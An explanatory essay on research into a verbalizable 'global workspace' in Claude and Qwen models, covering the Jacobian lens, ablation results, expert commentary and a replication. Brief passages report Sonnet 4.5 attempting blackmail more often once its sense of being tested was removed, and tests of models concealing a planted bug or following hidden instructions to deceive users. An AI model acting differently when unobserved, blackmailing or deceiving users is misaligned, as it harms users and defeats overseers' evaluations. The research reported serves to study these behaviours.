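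The workspace holds little at once, so information has to compete for a place in it. In a later, neuron-based version of the theory, entry is all or nothing. A very faint image causes brief activity in a few specialised regions, while a slightly stronger one sets off lasting activity across much of the brain. This sudden change is called ignition.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for access consciousness in Anthropic's Claude models. They first found the internal representations that a model could put into words if asked. They then tested whether the model also reasoned with these representations and used them for many different tasks, and whether it could do routine tasks without them. They took no position on whether the models feel anything.

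### The Jacobian lens

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds patterns in a model's activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, it starts from

J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t)

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the activation at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a tiny change in the earlier activation would change the later one. Both activations are lists of numbers, so J_ℓ is a table with one entry for every pairing of a number in the first list with a number in the second. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over token positions and over 1,000 passages of text. To read an activation, they calculate

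word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

Multiplying the activation by J_ℓ estimates its typical effect on the last layer. "Norm" rescales the result, and W is the table the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which give a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers. A small increase in the first number raises the score for "spider" by 1.5 times that increase in one passage and 0.5 times in another, so its average effect is 1. Increasing the second number raises the score in one passage and lowers it equally in the other, so its average effect is 0. If the third also averages 0, the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0). If the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), an activation of (5, 1, 4) scores 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant"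 before rescaling. Averaging cancels effects specific to one passage and leaves the model's general tendency to say the word.

Each token in the vocabulary has one such direction, but only about 25 are noticeably active at any point in a text. The J-space is the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, and its contents are meaningful only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers.

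Those 25 directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because many of them are related words. When a model read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words were present in the J-space at a time across all layers, and only one or two in any single layer. The lens also misses some ideas, because it can only find ideas that a single token names.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

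The researchers repeated the test on 50 questions with a known hidden step, replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that fitted the replacement became the top choice 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so these results are only weak evidence of an improvement with size.

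Swapping the animals, which are the hidden step, took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers. This suggests that the model uses the hidden step before it has worked out the answer. If swapping the animals had changed the answer only because the direction for "spider" contains a little of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also compared the J-space with the rest of the same representation. They built a representation of each hidden step from average activations, without using the lens, and split it into a J-space part, which typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping only the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers also kept the new concept from re-entering the J-space.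 This is stronger evidence than an ordinary ablation because swapping the larger part had a smaller effect.

The same representation can also serve several tasks. When the researchers replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. But the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may not capture how it represents them.

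Routine tasks, such as continuing a text, were unaffected. When "French" replaced "Spanish" in a model's J-space, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Information about the passage's language must therefore also have been elsewhere in the network, in a form that the model could use for writing but not for answering questions.

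### Removing the J-space

For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed most of what was active in the J-space, whatever it was:

1. At each token and in each of a range of layers, they found the ten most active directions.
2. They spared any direction whose word was among the model's ten likeliest next tokens, so that the model could still say what it was about to say.
3. They set the activation's component along the other directions to zero and let the calculation continue.

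The ablation was done at three strengths, light, medium and heavy, which differed in the range of layers. As a control, randomly chosen directions were removed over the medium range. The intact Sonnet 4.5 almost always correctly answered questions with a hidden step, but heavy ablation reduced its accuracy on them to nearly zero. Its next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less, so someone who measured only the model's loss on such text might underestimate the damage.

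The full set of tests had fourteen tasks, with the intact Haiku 4.5 as a smaller model for comparison:

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no change, even under heavy ablation | MMLU exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a text, judging sentiment, judging grammar |
| Fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5 | questions with a hidden step, trivia, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |
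| Depended on whether the model wrote out its steps | school maths problems, which held up much better with written steps than with direct answers |

A natural explanation for the maths result is that a model can reread an intermediate result it has written down, so it no longer has to hold that result in its activations. The MMLU score hardly changed in a model that had lost nearly all its ability to use an unwritten intermediate step, which shows that a popular measure of general ability can miss such a loss.

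The results don't divide neatly into reasoning and memory, because trivia was one of the tasks that suffered badly. Yet Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. Exam questions also require facts, but they include the right answer among the options, so the model may need the J-space to come up with an answer but not to recognise one. Trivia questions may also describe their subject indirectly, so the model first has to identify it.

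Some of the damage may be to the model's wording rather than its thinking. The lens looks for directions that lead a model to produce certain words later, so removing them could disrupt the words it would have used in a summary or a sonnet. Sparing the most likely next tokens protects only the next word. This objection is weaker for questions with a hidden step, because the model never produces that step in its output. The random control is also less informative than it sounds, because ten random directions would normally carry much less of an activation than its ten most active ones. The contrast between tasks is more convincing, because the same procedure ruined performance on some tasks and spared it on others.

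The researchers also asked several Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness with the J-space removed in a narrower range of layers. The models still wrote coherently, but in a more mechanical style with far less language about sensations and feelings. The same happened when the models described the experience of an imagined person waiting for bad news. So the J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, and this result is not evidence that the models have experiences themselves.

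Removing about 29 representations of being in a test, such as "fake" and "fictional", from Sonnet 4.5 meant that it said it was being tested in 3% of runs instead of 71%. It also attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before the removal.

### Does this count against size?

The ablation changed none of the parameters, yet Sonnet 4.5 fell below a smaller model on half of the tasks. Removing almost any large part of a network does damage, so this drop alone proves little. The result is more interesting because Gurnee and colleagues chose the part to remove for being easy to put into words, not for its effect on test scores, and removing it damaged particular abilities.

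The J-space developed during training without anyone designing it. It is still a product of the parameters, so a developer couldn't leave it out while keeping the same parameter values.

Size may also help a model develop a good workspace. When the researchers asked models to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the J-space more often in larger models. The researchers don't know whether small models have an equally rich workspace, a less reliable one or none. If larger networks reliably develop better workspaces, the workspace is part of why size helps, and parameter count would capture some of its effect.

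The ablation therefore supports a limited version of the dependence claim, that some abilities within one model depend on a part that resembles access consciousness. It doesn't show that differences in this part explain why two intact models of equal size differ in ability. To test that, researchers could take several models with the same parameter count, measure how well each one's J-space carries hidden steps, and check whether this predicts reasoning ability better than loss does.

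### How much like a human workspace?

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects three responses to the research that Anthropic invited. One is by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the neuron-based version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They say a conscious machine must make information available throughout the system and monitor itself, and they see clear signs of the first ability and early signs of the second.

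Dehaene and Naccache also asked for more tests and received some of the results before they finished. In one, the Anthropic team tested for ignition by giving a model a blend of two country names in place of one and varying the proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the J-space begins to have meaningful contents, the activation switched sharply from one country to the other.

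Another test drew on the idea that people have to be aware of something to avoid it deliberately. A passage mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either the country it implied or a different one. Removing the implied country from the earlier part of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name it, but the model failed about five times as often when it had to name a different country. This supports the comparison with awareness better than a general loss of accuracy would, because both tasks use the same information and only one requires the model to avoid saying it.

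Large differences remain between the brain and a language model. In the brain, loops between regions sustain the contents of the workspace, while a model's activity passes through its layers only once per token. Dehaene and Naccache think that depth may partly substitute for these loops, and that a model can also build on its earlier words. They add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of a conversation, which probably leaves it without a continuous sense of self. Unlike many researchers, they expect the question of what experience feels like to disappear once science explains how conscious information works.

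### One workspace or many useful parts?

In their commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are privileged, meaning the model can report them and reason with them flexibly. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling which representations enter it and what effects they have. The strongest is that this stream is the workspace described by global workspace theory, which connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them.

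They find the evidence for the weakest claim strong but aren't convinced of the other two. The lens selects directions that affect what a model says, so it would tend to find influential representations even if each one worked through a separate mechanism. Some of the network's components seem to specialise in passing J-space contents from one token to another, but this finding is an average, and those components may carry only fragments of those contents. No one has identified what controls what enters J-space.

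If the J-space is one mechanism, removing it tests what a model can do without that mechanism. If it is a collection of separate representations that happen to be easy to put into words, the researchers removed many useful things at once, and it's no surprise that the model got worse. Butlin and colleagues still consider the research the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from studies of their internal mechanisms, though they are very uncertain whether the models have experiences.

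Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes it more plainly as a working memory. To work out (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down, a network has to represent 7 somewhere. If many parts of the network use such intermediate results, storing them in a common format is efficient, much as programmers agree on a standard way for programs to exchange data. Nanda finds the evidence for a working memory convincing, but takes no strong position on whether it is like a global workspace.

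On this account, multi-step reasoning fails because the ablation erases a calculation's intermediate results. This explanation doesn't mention awareness, but it may be compatible with one that does, because according to global workspace theory, conscious access in people is a matter of making information widely available. Whether a shared working memory counts as awareness then depends on how awareness is defined.

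### A replication on an open-weight model

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. They calculated the lens from 25 passages instead of 1,000. The results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 |
|---|---|
| Hidden steps in several languages | replicated |
| Hidden steps in text with typing errors | replicated |
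| Changing which item the model says it chose | weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | moderate success |
| Factual questions with a hidden step | changing the answer directly worked better than changing the hidden step |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | failed |

The factual result is the most troublesome because the spider experiment depends on the hidden step having its own effect. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. The directions for France and Paris, for instance, may be so closely related that the model could get from one to the other without a real second step. He thinks the failures with rhymes and arithmetic could be due to mistakes by his team or to Qwen being a weaker model. If Qwen's weakness is the reason, some of these effects may appear only in more capable models, but one replication can't show this.

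The replication did not include the fourteen-task ablation, so the most direct evidence that capability depends on the J-space still comes from Anthropic's tests of its own model.

Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean". Nanda's team also found that the lens often detected these tokens when Qwen read an ambiguous sentence. The team then pushed Qwen's activations away from these phrases. When a user said that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, Qwen normally explained the pun, but with the push it described the health benefits of eggs. It also recognised the context less often across several kinds of wordplay.

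Removing the phrases that signal confusion had little effect. The model got worse only when the team pushed its activations in the opposite direction, which may have disrupted other things too. The team also chose only two prompts of each kind, so this seems like weak evidence that removing a sign of confusion makes a model worse at resolving it.

### Adding contents to the workspace

Post-training adds something like a point of view to the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after post-training as it read a message from a user who had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. When the user said their pain had gone, the post-trained model's J-space already contained "dangerous" and "WARNING", while the earlier version's contained only words such as "pain" and "feels". Parameter count doesn't capture this difference, because the two versions are the same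 size. But both gave similar replies in the examples the researchers chose, so the difference didn't obviously make either version more capable.

Another experiment deliberately added contents and then removed them. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks and trained it to answer a question about which principles it should be considering. The training never showed it how to behave in the tasks. The researchers then tested it without interruptions on scenarios that tempted it to be dishonest. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is more honest.

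| Test | Original model | After training | After training, with the added contents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a software bug that the agent had planted | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Following hidden instructions to deceive a user | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared in the J-space more often. Removing these and similar words undid most of the improvement on the first test. On the second test, where higher scores are worse, the removal raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23. It also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so only part of the trained model's rise reflects the loss of what training had added. The experiment changed the contents of the J-space and the model's behaviour without changing the model's size, but it measured honesty and didn't test whether the model could do anything new. Nanda also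 points out that other theories of how language models work could have led someone to try the same training.

### Adding a model of oneself

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory makes a more specific prediction about capability. It holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and that people are describing this model when they report being conscious. Graziano argues that the model helps the brain control its attention. Gurnee and colleagues see a possible parallel in the J-space, which contained words such as "thinking" and "imagine" as well as the concept that an AI model was holding in mind.

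In *The Attention Schema Theory in a Neural Network Agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained a small network to play a simple catching game in which it had to follow a moving object with a spotlight of attention. One version of the network also received a representation of the current state of its own attention, called an attention schema. That version learned to control the spotlight and play well. The version without the schema had difficulty learning, even though it had enough information to learn the game in principle. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers switched off the schema in a trained network.

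This is the clearest case of gaining an ability by adding a kind of self-awareness. But the researchers gave the network its schema instead of letting it develop one, and the game was designed to require control of attention. A network will also do badly when it loses any useful input it has learned to rely on. The study shows that a self-model can help a small agent with one task, but not whether a language model would benefit from one or already has something equivalent.

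In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to classify images and text, and had some of them also learn to model themselves by predicting their own activations. A network can make this prediction easier by becoming more predictable, and the self-modelling networks did. Their parameter values were less spread out, and they scored lower on a mathematical measure of complexity. The effect grew as training put more weight on self-prediction.

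The complexity measure reflects roughly how many of its parameters a network effectively uses, so two networks of the same size can differ on it. In that sense, self-modelling changed something that parameter count misses. It made the networks simpler but did not give them a new ability. Weight decay can also favour simpler solutions, as it did in Nanda's arithmetic network, without giving a network a model of itself.
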